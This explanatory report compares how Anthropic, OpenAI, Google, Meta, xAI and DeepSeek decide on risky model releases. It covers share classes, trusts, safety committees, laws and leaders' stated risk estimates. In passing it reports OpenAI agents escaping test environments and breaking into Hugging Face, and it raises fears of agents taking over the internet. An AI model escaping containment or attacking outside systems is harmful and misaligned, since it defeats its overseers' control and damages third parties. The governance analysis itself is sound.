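Anthropic's Class F share casts 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Founder LLC owns the share, and its seven members are Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela. A majority of them directs the share, so four people can win any general vote even if every other shareholder opposes them. Protos noted that Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member.

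Dario Amodei therefore has one vote in seven and needs three colleagues to vote with him to win. The founders' ordinary shareholdings are also nearly equal. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 245 million shares for him on 30 September 2026 and about 241 million for his sister, the fewest of any founder. It adds that each *continuing* founder has a vote, which suggests that three votes would be enough to win once two founders had left.

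The Class F share is stronger than the ten-vote shares founders usually hold. Founders with ten-vote shares lose influence as they sell them or the company issues new stock. As thezvi points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the Class F share keeps its 50.1% however many ordinary shares Anthropic issues. It lapses once most of the founders have gone, but it has no fixed expiry date of the kind Bebchuk and Kastiel proposed.

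Anthropic's founders also bear very little of the cost of their decisions. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the listing, a 2% stake is worth $30 billion. The Straits Times reports that the founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which would leave each of them about $6 billion. If a long pause cut the company's value by a tenth, each founder would lose about $600 million, while shareholders as a whole would lose $150 billion. This makes an expensive pause easier for the founders to accept, but it also means they would lose little by pausing for a bad reason.

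### What the trust can do to Amodei

The second special share, Class T, belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and have experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trust elects and removes four of the seven directors. The holder of the Class F share chooses the other three.

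The trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. If the trustees wanted Amodei out because he had refused to hold back a dangerous model, they would first ask their four directors to act. They could not order the directors to do so, because Delaware directors owe their duties to the company, not to whoever elected them. If the directors refused, the trustees would have to remove them, find replacements and wait for the new majority to vote. The founders could not block this by voting, since they have no say over the trust's seats.

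The founders likewise cannot dismiss Amodei on their own. Even if six of them agreed that he should go and used the Class F share to replace all three directors they control, the new directors would still be one vote short of a majority.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) credits the trust with the power to stop company decisions, but that power is indirect. The trust chooses four directors, who can pass a resolution forbidding a release. If a chief executive carries out a decision two days after making it, the time needed to use this power may matter more than the power itself.

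It is also unclear whether the trust has four directors of its own. Anthropic announced on 14 April 2026 that trust-appointed directors had become a majority with the arrival of Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. When Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, tried to reconstruct the board before the listing, he could reach a majority only by counting someone whose appointment Anthropic had not attributed to the trust. He came to think this was probably Daniela Amodei. Jay Kreps left the board in May, which by Kingston's count left three trust-appointed directors and three others.

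Thezvi's analysis of the prospectus also describes one of the trust's seats as "trickier" than the others. If a founder fills that seat, the trust has three independent directors out of seven, and it would have to remove the founder to get a working majority against Amodei. It may well have the right to do that, but removing a co-founder would start an open fight, while speaking privately with four sympathetic directors would not.

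Other arrangements give the founders more influence over the board than their number of seats implies. Daniela Amodei is Anthropic's president and chairs the board. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, explains that the trust's control of the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, so it doesn't need an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic is using this exemption to put Amodei on that committee. The trust's power exists to check the managers, but it has allowed a manager onto a committee from which she would otherwise be barred. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, is the lead independent director.

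The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members at the time of the filing were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both have run or overseen large organisations, but neither is a specialist in AI. Kingston noticed the same lack of AI specialists on the trust. By his account, it was down to three trustees in mid-2026: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, Richard Fontaine, a specialist in national security, and Ben Bernanke, a former head of the American central bank. The AI safety experts among the early trustees had left, and nobody with a similar background had replaced them. Thezvi calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

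Aghion and Tirole's model would predict this weakness. Trustees who cannot judge a test result themselves will rely on people who can, and most of those people work for Amodei. But staff who disagreed with him could take their evidence to the trustees, and three outsiders with no money at stake might be easier to approach than a board that includes two Amodeis.

### Who can get rid of the trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a weaker check on shareholders because they have had a way to abolish it from the start. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the trust's own lawyers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that a supermajority of shareholders could change the arrangement, and that the required supermajority would grow as the company's technology became more powerful. It describes the arrangement as a modest experiment.

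The LessWrong post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reports that its author had to obtain the charter from the State of Delaware to find out how large the supermajority must be, a rule the charter calls the "Transfer Approval Threshold". The author had earlier suggested that the trust might be powerless, and still had those concerns after reading the charter, but was slightly reassured to have found nothing worse.

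Legal scholars disagree about whether it is a defect that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School and a co-author defended this power in a paper that Fortune (2026) summarised in June. They preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's partly for this reason, as they were concerned about incompetent or obstructive guardians whom nobody can remove. Somebody worried about catastrophic risk would see the power as a defect, because the trustees are most likely to annoy investors by insisting on an expensive pause.

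All of that describes the company before it listed. The prospectus seems to have moved the power to overrule the trust from the investors to the founders and staff. According to thezvi, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. The employees vote through Class E shares, which carry no profits and give votes on a few special matters. Employees get these votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Stokel-Walker's article, though, stresses that any change would be hard because several parties must agree.

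These descriptions are compatible. Founders who wanted to remove the trust would have to persuade a large part of their staff, and AI researchers who have given away their shares would probably be harder to persuade than most. But if founders and staff agreed that a pause was foolish, the trust could not resist them for long. The arrangement protects the mission from outside investors much better than it protects against a mistake that everyone at Anthropic shares.

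After Anthropic's founders leave, its Class F and Class E shares disappear, and the board splits into three groups whose members serve staggered three-year terms. An outsider would then need several years of elections to take control of the seats that shareholders elect. Anthropic has also planned for the trust's share reaching someone who should not hold it. KSL reports that the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose.

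### Who decides on a risky release at Anthropic

Kevin Frazier said he had seen no explicit mandate to leave release decisions to Anthropic's board. Without one, Delaware's default rule leaves those decisions to Amodei until the board takes them from him. Four directors could do that at one meeting, either for a particular model or by requiring board approval for every future release, whether or not the prospectus mentions that power.

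Published accounts of Anthropic's prospectus describe elections, share classes and committees, but prospectuses do not usually explain how a company makes operational decisions. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is more informative. In the version in force during 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough. Before going ahead, they had to send their decision and the reports behind it to the board and the trust. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the trust.

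The framework gave Amodei a partner, the Responsible Scaling Officer, and gave the board and trustees information early enough to object, but it did not require their consent. McCandlish, the first to hold the post, and Kaplan, who took over in October 2024, are both members of Founder LLC. A co-founder is a better check than a subordinate would be because he has the standing to argue. But he shares Amodei's history and most of his colleagues, and in the voting model a second voter who thinks like the first adds little.

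Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026 and dropped its earlier pledge to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A worried director could have held the chief executive to that pledge. Without it, the decision whether to stop depends more on the judgement of whoever makes it.

Anthropic's contracts limit all of these people. Thezvi, quoting a Wall Street Journal report on a draft of the prospectus, puts the company's cloud computing agreements at about $450 billion over seven to ten years, most of which it cannot cancel. Spread evenly, that is between $45 billion and $64 billion a year. The company had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, enough to cover those bills for two or three years with no revenue. A six-week delay to a training run does not threaten its ability to pay, since customers go on paying for existing models. Withdrawing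 a model already on sale could, because it would reduce that revenue.

Anthropic warned investors in its registration statement that its public benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, at a near-term cost to shareholders, according to NDTV Profit. A shareholder who read that before buying would struggle to claim that a pause was a betrayal. Thezvi complains that in the same document Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, and presents slowing down as something the whole industry would have to do together.

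### OpenAI's committee with a veto

OpenAI has the clearest written veto of any frontier company. Under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, Altman or his delegate decides after the internal Safety Advisory Group makes its recommendation, and the board can reverse the chief executive's decision. The April 2025 version requires safeguards before release for models that reach "High" capability, and also during development for those that reach "Critical", so the same procedure covers some training decisions.

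The stronger power to stop a release comes from outside the company, through a memorandum OpenAI signed with California's attorney general when it restructured in October 2025. Stokel-Walker reports that the memorandum lets the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the non-profit foundation, require changes up to and including halting a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee can therefore act when it thinks the thresholds managers wrote are wrong.

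The memorandum also requires the commercial company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. Anthropic's directors have to balance the two. On paper, then, an OpenAI director who votes for an expensive delay is in an easier legal position than an Anthropic director who does the same.

The veto is written in terms of release, but much of the trouble in 2026 came earlier, during tests and training. The power to refuse a launch would not by itself have stopped the agents that got out of OpenAI's test environments. The three signatures in the voting model had the same weakness.

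The Safety and Security Committee also has to disagree with people it works beside. The foundation owns 26% of the commercial company and appoints and removes all its directors. At the time of the restructuring, every foundation director, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, except Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee. If nearly the same people sit on both boards, the foundation's board adds almost no independent judgement. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thought it hard for directors in that position "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

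Delaware's attorney general had asked that, within a year, at least two foundation directors, including the committee's chair, not sit on the company's board. In September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who attends the company's board meetings without a vote. Christiano is one of the best-known researchers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. He is one of the few directors in the industry who can understand a safety report without help.

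Dismissing Altman would take a majority of the company's directors, or a foundation board willing to replace those directors. Nobody outside the foundation can remove the foundation's directors, because a non-profit has no shareholders. This troubled Fried, who also doubted that the October 2025 terms were permanent. He told Fortune that if the structure made it hard to list OpenAI at a good price, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

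### Google, Meta and SpaceX

The remaining American companies have no trust, safety committee or similar body that is independent of their managers, so they differ mainly in who holds the votes.

Alphabet has three classes of shares, which carry ten votes, one vote and no votes each. Page and Brin own most of the ten-vote shares and together have slightly more than half of the votes. Each has roughly a quarter, so neither controls the company alone. Both sit on the board, but Pichai runs the business as chief executive. The two founders can together overrule him, and either they or Pichai can overrule Hassabis, who runs DeepMind. DeepMind spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure that would have given it more independence, but Google ended the talks in 2021.

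Of the three leading laboratories, Google has the vaguest decision rule. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines levels of capability that call for extra safeguards. Under the February 2025 version, response plans go to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" for approval, with several councils of the company's own people named as examples. The framework does not name a person with the final say, so the decision could be collective or could go to Pichai when the councils disagree.

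Meta is the simplest case. In 2025 Zuckerberg had about 13% of its shares but about 61% of the votes, close to what the formula for ten-vote shares gives, so the directors' right to dismiss him gives them little power over him. Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, a group of senior leaders, all of whom work for Zuckerberg, reviews the risks and may approve a model, ask for more safeguards or refuse it. Meta also commits to stop development if it cannot reduce a risk that it classes as critical. The framework describes how Meta would reach a recommendation but gives little indication of what would happen if Zuckerberg rejected it.

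SpaceX absorbed Musk's xAI in early 2026 and then listed on the stock market. The Straits Times contrasts SpaceX's listing, which concentrated power in Musk, with Anthropic's, which spread it among seven people. xAI began in 2023 as a public benefit corporation and dropped that status in 2024. SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, after a Delaware judge cancelled Musk's pay award at Tesla. Texas now lets listed companies bar shareholders who own less than 3% of the shares from suing directors on the company's behalf.

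In its risk management framework of August 2025, xAI made particular employees responsible for particular risks but did not set up a committee that could refuse a release. Anyone at xAI who wanted to overrule Musk would have neither enough votes nor a procedure for doing so.

### DeepSeek

Outsiders know much less about DeepSeek, because it is a private Chinese company and publishes no accounts. Corporate records that journalists examined in early 2025 showed Liang controlling about 84% of it, directly and through other entities. No other investor was on record with a comparable stake at the time. Liang is also the chief executive, so no one else can dismiss him.

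DeepSeek has published research on its models and some safety test results, but through 2025 it had no safety framework with thresholds or a named decision-maker. It did sign voluntary safety commitments that a Chinese industry association organised in December 2024. The state is the outside body that can block a release, because companies must pass a security assessment and register a generative AI service before offering it to the Chinese public. The assessment, though, is largely about content the government forbids.

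DeepSeek usually publishes the weights of its models, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anybody can download and run them. A company that sells access over the internet can withdraw a model later if a danger appears. Liang has to decide before publication because nobody can undo the release.

### What the law asks of directors

Governments have mostly required companies to document who is responsible and to report when things go wrong, rather than requiring boards to approve frontier models.

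Delaware's general law comes closest to imposing a personal duty. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting the company's most serious risks to them. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case about an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, the state's Supreme Court let shareholders sue directors who had no board-level process for monitoring food safety. Dangerous model behaviour is surely a risk of that kind for a frontier AI company. But the duty only requires directors to monitor such risks, so those who receive a frightening report, discuss it seriously and approve the release have probably met it.

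As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must have directors who weigh the public's interests, but members of the public cannot sue them for failing to. Only shareholders can, and in a listed company they need to own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Delaware law also protects directors whose balancing decisions are informed and disinterested, which would cover most decisions to release or to pause.

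The European Union's AI Act regulates the most capable general-purpose models, and its July 2025 code of practice sets out how a company can comply. Companies that sign the code promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They also promise to assign oversight of those risks at the level of the board or an equivalent independent body, to give the people responsible enough resources, and to have someone check their work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

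The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves the company to decide what is acceptable, so a board that trusts its chief executive can adopt his view. But the European Commission can override the company under the AI Act. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information from a company, fine it up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, and order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the European market. These powers also apply to companies that did not sign the code, such as Meta, but they do not allow the Commission to stop a training run in Texas.

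California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers. Developers must pass those reports, with the company's responses, to their officers and directors at least once a quarter. This makes it harder for a leader to hide evidence from colleagues, which did so much damage in the voting model. But quarterly reports may come too late when release schedules are measured in weeks.

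The same Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, explain their internal governance, and review their safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, including for breaking its own framework. The fines make the frameworks slightly more binding, but they also reward companies for promising less, because a framework that leaves every decision to the chief executive's judgement is very difficult to violate.

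The version of the RAISE Act that New York legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden companies to release a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would have given any cautious director or safety officer a strong argument inside the company that such a release was illegal. After negotiations with the governor, the state settled on disclosure and incident-reporting duties much like California's, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

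The newest of these texts is the White House accord of 29 September 2026, signed by Trump and executives of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The voluntary accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but no court can enforce it. Because Zuckerberg elects Meta's board, a committee reporting to that board would be in much the same position as Meta's present directors.

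The table gives each company's position on paper. Where a framework has changed or is silent, the entry is the latest rule described above.

| Company | Who can dismiss the leader | Who decides on release | Who can veto | Known use of the veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four of seven directors. The trust elects four, the founders elect three | Chief executive with the Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 policy) | A board majority. The trust only by replacing directors | None made public |
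| OpenAI | A majority of the company's directors, all of whom the foundation appoints | Chief executive or his delegate, on the advisory group's recommendation | The board, and the foundation's Safety and Security Committee | None made public |
| Google | Alphabet's board, which Page and Brin can replace if they agree | Internal councils, with no named final decision-maker | Pichai, the board, or Page and Brin together | None made public |
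| Meta | The board on paper. Zuckerberg can replace it | A group of senior leaders | Zuckerberg | Not known |
| SpaceX (xAI) | The board on paper. Musk has the decisive votes | No named body | Musk | Not known |
| DeepSeek | Liang, as majority owner | Not published | Liang, and Chinese regulators for public services | Not known |

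## What the leaders say they believe, and whether it predicts what they do

The head of an AI company usually has a view on a pause before any director or trustee hears about it, whatever the company's charter allows. In the pause model, his choice depends on how likely he thinks a disaster is, how heavily he weighs it, and what he expects rivals to do. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Musk and Zuckerberg have all spoken publicly about some of these factors, so we can compare their statements with what their companies did.

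### Stated odds of disaster

Amodei and Musk have put numbers on the danger, while the other three have described it in words.

| Leader | Date | How likely he said a disaster was |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | January 2023 | No number, but the bad case is "lights out for all of us" |
| Amodei | October 2023 | Between 10% and 25% for a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation |
| Amodei | September 2025 | A 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" |
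| Hassabis | July 2025 | No number, but above zero and probably not negligible |
| Musk | March 2024 | About 10% or 20% that AI ends humanity |
| Zuckerberg | July 2017 | No number, but talk of doomsday is "pretty irresponsible" |

These answers are hard to compare. Musk meant the end of humanity, while "really, really badly" could include disasters that most people survive. Zuckerberg's remark is also much older than the others, and in 2025 he accepted that superintelligence would bring new safety problems. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Musk and Zuckerberg did not sign it.

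In his November essay, Amodei objected to treating the danger as a fixed number, like the odds in a roll of dice, because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. That is reasonable, but it means his 25% can't serve as *p* in the pause model. The figure also covers AI in general, as do the survey answers of AI researchers, which can't serve as *p* either.

When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, Musk said that even if AI turned out badly, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". If he meant it, he gives less weight to a catastrophe than most people would, and his estimate of a 10% or 20% chance of one would be less likely to make him stop.

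### Why Amodei changed his mind about slowing down

In March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Musk signed it, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, and founded xAI the same year. Altman criticised the letter for missing most of the technical detail, according to Inc. Russia. A month before the letter, in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, he had promised that the company would act as if the risks were existential, but also wrote that stopping AI development forever was neither possible nor desirable.

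Most of these leaders moved towards favouring a slowdown during 2026. In January, Amodei (2026) was still warning in *The Adolescence of Technology* against "doomerism", meaning both the belief that disaster is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about it. In a June post, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an international organisation that could slow development when necessary. The Decoder pointed out in *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* that this was in tension with the same post's goal of building an automated AI researcher. In July, Altman said on a podcast that development might have to slow, but that he could not see how to arrange this without large developers shutting out competitors or appearing to collude.

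Amodei changed his mind in September for two reasons. Progress had been faster since the summer, which he attributed mainly to AI helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by an attack in July, when a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet.

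He also explained that he had thought a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 the models misbehaved in ways worth studying, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

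This argument can explain his change of mind even if his estimate of the danger stayed the same. In the earlier example, a risk-neutral leader would accept a six-week delay that halved the risk if he put the danger above about 2%. If the delay cut the risk by only a hundredth, he would accept it only above about 50%. So a leader who put the danger at 25% throughout could refuse a delay in 2023 and choose one in 2026. The same reasoning would apply to his rivals, because better models made delay more useful to everyone.

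### Nine hours in September

Amodei published the first essay on Saturday 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", said OpenAI had been discussing this for weeks, and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Hassabis called the direction correct and said the details needed work. Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* gives his titles as chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, so he may have less to do with individual releases than a chief executive would.

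They had not agreed on a policy. Infobae's *Los cuatro jefes de la IA ya coinciden en frenar* (2026) compared the four positions and found that each was different:

- Amodei wanted evaluators inside each company first, then coordination between companies with the government's permission, and then a global agreement.
- Hassabis had proposed a standards body in July, modelled on the industry-funded regulator of American stockbrokers. Companies would give it their models up to 30 days before release, and it could coordinate a slowdown. He did not commit Google DeepMind to admitting evaluators.
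- Altman matched Amodei's first step and promised more later.
- Musk did not say what Amodei was right about. A few days earlier he had dismissed as staged the resignation of Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose warnings had helped to start the debate.

Musk suggested in a July interview that rivals test one another's models before release, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. Such testing would catch some dangerous releases but would not slow the training of the next model.

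Altman clarified the next day that OpenAI would not wait for legislation or for an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, and that pacing did not mean stopping. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he said OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that a run is safe, before any reinforcement learning likely to make a model much more capable. Later that month he told the United Nations Security Council that developers should not train a system unless they could make a strong case that people would stay in control of it. OpenAI's earlier safety rules mostly concerned finished models, so this was a change in what he said a company should do.

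Zuckerberg disagreed with all four. On 15 September he wrote that every laboratory already had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely. His reasons were that customers will not want agents that disobey them and that companies are liable for the harm their models cause (Mathur 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). He also said that Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking anyone else to do the same.

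Amodei and Altman fear that a company that slows down alone will lose ground to careless competitors. Zuckerberg's forecast is very different. He wrote, in a post that ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) reproduces, "Any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind." If he is right, a leader loses little by being careful alone. But customers see only the finished product, so they cannot tell that a model behaved dangerously during training, and the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a company from risking a disaster whose damages it could not pay.

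The essays that Anthropic and OpenAI published on 30 November disagree about how to make rivals cooperate. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* contrasts agreement between laboratories with law. Altman and Brockman want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, measured partly by how well a model predicts the next word in a text. They do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Amodei wants public agencies or licensed testers to be able to block training or release.

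Altman presented his support for limiting superintelligence as a departure from his instincts, calling it "not a natural position for me to be excited about" in a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). He and Brockman also said that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered human control. In 2023 he had ruled out stopping forever, but he now accepts, at least in principle, a condition under which he would.

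### Warning about a race while running in it

Some critics think these warnings contradict what the companies do. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thezvi complained that Amodei's January essay described a danger that might kill everyone and then affirmed his commitment to racing because others would go ahead regardless. In his response to the November essay, thezvi argued that Anthropic's effort to set a good example is also part of a race to superintelligence, and that competitors copy the racing as well as the good example.

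The companies' behavior offers some support for this. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, notes that this estimate came out weeks before the November essay. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites the Washington Post's finding that Anthropic and OpenAI had kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slower pace.

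The leaders argue that it is better to have a careful developer at the front than none. Amodei's version is the "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic publishes safety techniques that others can use, and its good practices attract staff whom its rivals also want. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in that practice. He claims that the overall risk is lower than it would be if Anthropic did not exist, but admits that leading the field also speeds it up.

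Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 25% with Anthropic at the frontier. A leader who wants to avoid catastrophe should keep going if the chance would rise to 28% without Anthropic, because a less careful company would take its place, but stop if it would fall to 22%, because the whole field would slow down. He could truthfully tell an interviewer "25%" in either case. Warning about AI while building it is therefore not a contradiction, but the justification for doing both depends on a comparison with a world without Anthropic, which nobody can observe.

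Amodei's case is weakest on why Anthropic should be in front. He concedes in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not leading. As thezvi points out, that makes the extra speed harder to justify. Any founder who believes he is more careful than his rivals can also make the same argument. OpenAI's founders were worried about Google, Amodei left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and Musk founded xAI as an alternative to both, each adding another company to the race.

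### Judging personality from a distance

Temperament is hard to judge from prepared statements, so management researchers look for signs that executives give unintentionally. Chatterjee and Hambrick (2007), in *It's All about Me*, estimated the narcissism of 111 chief executives in the American computer industry. They recorded how prominent the chief executive's photograph was in the annual report, how often press releases named him, how often he said "I" rather than "we" in interviews, and how much more he earned than the next best-paid executive. Companies with more narcissistic chief executives made more and larger takeovers, and their results were more extreme, both good and bad.

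These signs tended to occur together, so they probably measure something real. But that might be the company's habit of promoting its boss, since communications staff choose the photographs and write the press releases. They often also write the chief executive's annual letter to shareholders, which other researchers have searched for signs of optimism or fear.

The pronoun measure looks particularly doubtful. *Narcissism and the Use of Personal Pronouns Revisited* (Carey and colleagues, 2015) compared more than 4,800 people's scores on narcissism tests with how often they used words like "I", and found almost no correlation (about 0.02). Chief executives may be different, because saying "I" about something the whole company did claims the credit. But Zuckerberg described the Muse delay both ways. He wrote "We just did it" in his September post, but said "I held Muse back for a few months"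 in an interview reported in Asianet Newsable's *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg Admits AI Moved Faster Than Metaverse Vision*. "I" may well be the more accurate account of who decided at Meta, but one word in an interview is weak evidence.

Other researchers ask trained observers to rate short videos of executives, or use software to estimate personality from what they say on calls with investors. These methods avoid relying on text that may be ghostwritten, but they still measure how a person behaves in public. The usual test for overconfidence is based on share options and is little help with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, because OpenAI is not listed and Anthropic's shares have traded only since November.

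Biography is also an imperfect guide to what leaders will do. Big Technology based its profile of Amodei on more than two dozen interviews with him, his friends, colleagues and competitors. The profile is useful on what motivates him, but it does not measure his attitude to risk. At the start of his September essay about slowing AI down, Amodei wrote that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Someone who knew only about his father's death might expect him to want AI as fast as possible.

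In December 2025 Amodei said that some competitors were "YOLO-ing", or betting recklessly, on data centres, and that he planned for the lower end of his revenue expectations, according to Storyboard18's *Anthropic Chief Dario Amodei warns of AI bubble*. Anthropic has since committed to about $450 billion of cloud computing. Revenue grew far beyond his forecasts in the meantime, so this doesn't prove that he was insincere, but it shows how quickly a cautious leader's commitments can grow when business is good.

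### Do the more worried leaders pause sooner?

If stated beliefs predicted pauses, Amodei should have paused first and longest, followed by Musk and then Zuckerberg. Amodei fits fairly well, since Anthropic halted some reinforcement learning for several weeks and then delayed a training run for at least six weeks. Musk does not fit, because he gave the second-highest number and had signed the 2023 letter, but in September he endorsed Amodei's essay without committing xAI to anything. Zuckerberg fits worst, because he rejected a coordinated slowdown but still held back a finished product for several months.

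Zuckerberg's delay is not directly comparable with Anthropic's, because a company can hold back a release to fix privacy and security problems without believing in any risk of catastrophe. But that is also a reason to doubt that a leader's view of extinction risk is much help in predicting his next decision.

The timing doesn't match the leaders' stated beliefs either. Amodei's estimate barely moved between 2023 and 2025, so it cannot explain why his company slowed down in 2026. Altman had given no numerical estimate, and OpenAI's pauses came after its own agents had caused trouble. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman said the company also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects to work on security. Incidents predict these decisions better than what leaders say in interviews does, with Anthropic's November delay the main exception.

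Leaders may not mean everything they say, because investors, recruits and regulators are listening. After the September essay, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* also quotes the investor Vinod Khosla on Musk's earlier call to slow down: "I 80% suspect" it was "so he could catch up". Altman has said that some people might use real risks, consciously or not, to argue for putting AI in a few hands.

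A statement is better evidence of belief when the speaker gives something up by making it, and some of these required little sacrifice. Altman said on the day of the September essay that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026 because of safety concerns, but his finance chief had already told staff that 2027 was the earliest likely date. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its six-week delay. They may have risen for other reasons, but investors evidently did not regard the delay as a serious loss. OpenAI's decision to publish its progress on next-word prediction is a little more convincing, because competitors can use the figures.

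Leaders whose stated views of the danger ranged from "non-zero" to 25% endorsed a slower pace within hours of each other, so their individual beliefs probably don't explain the timing. They had all seen the summer's break-ins and a July petition from more than 1,000 employees of AI companies, and they had the example of a rival who had gone first. This looks like the copying that DiMaggio and Powell described, or like several people reacting to the same news. The exception is Zuckerberg, who had seen the same news and whose shareholder votes make him the hardest of the five to pressure.

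Amodei has made one promise that outsiders can soon compare with his conduct. He said Anthropic would extend its delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. An extension would be a much greater sacrifice than the original six weeks, and would be good evidence that he meant it. If training starts on time, the safety work may have succeeded or he may never have intended to wait longer, and only the embedded evaluators could tell which.

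## OpenAI, November 2023: a board dismisses its chief executive and is undone

In the best-known attempt by a board to remove the head of a frontier AI company, OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023 and agreed to take him back late the following Tuesday. Much of the detail became public only because Musk sued OpenAI and several of the people involved testified under oath in 2025 and 2026.

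### Six directors and four votes

OpenAI began as a non-profit, and in 2023 the non-profit's board still governed everything, including the commercial company that sold ChatGPT. Investors in the commercial company, including Microsoft, the largest, had no votes and no seat on the board. The independent directors held no shares. On paper, this left the board unusually free to dismiss the chief executive.

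The board had six members. Three were executives: Altman; Brockman, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University. Dismissing Altman or Brockman took four votes, so if both opposed it, all four other members had to vote in favor.

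Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. In a pre-trial deposition in October 2025, parts of which appear online as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said it had not been feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The opportunity came only when several directors had left in quick succession, for different reasons, and OpenAI had not yet filled their seats.

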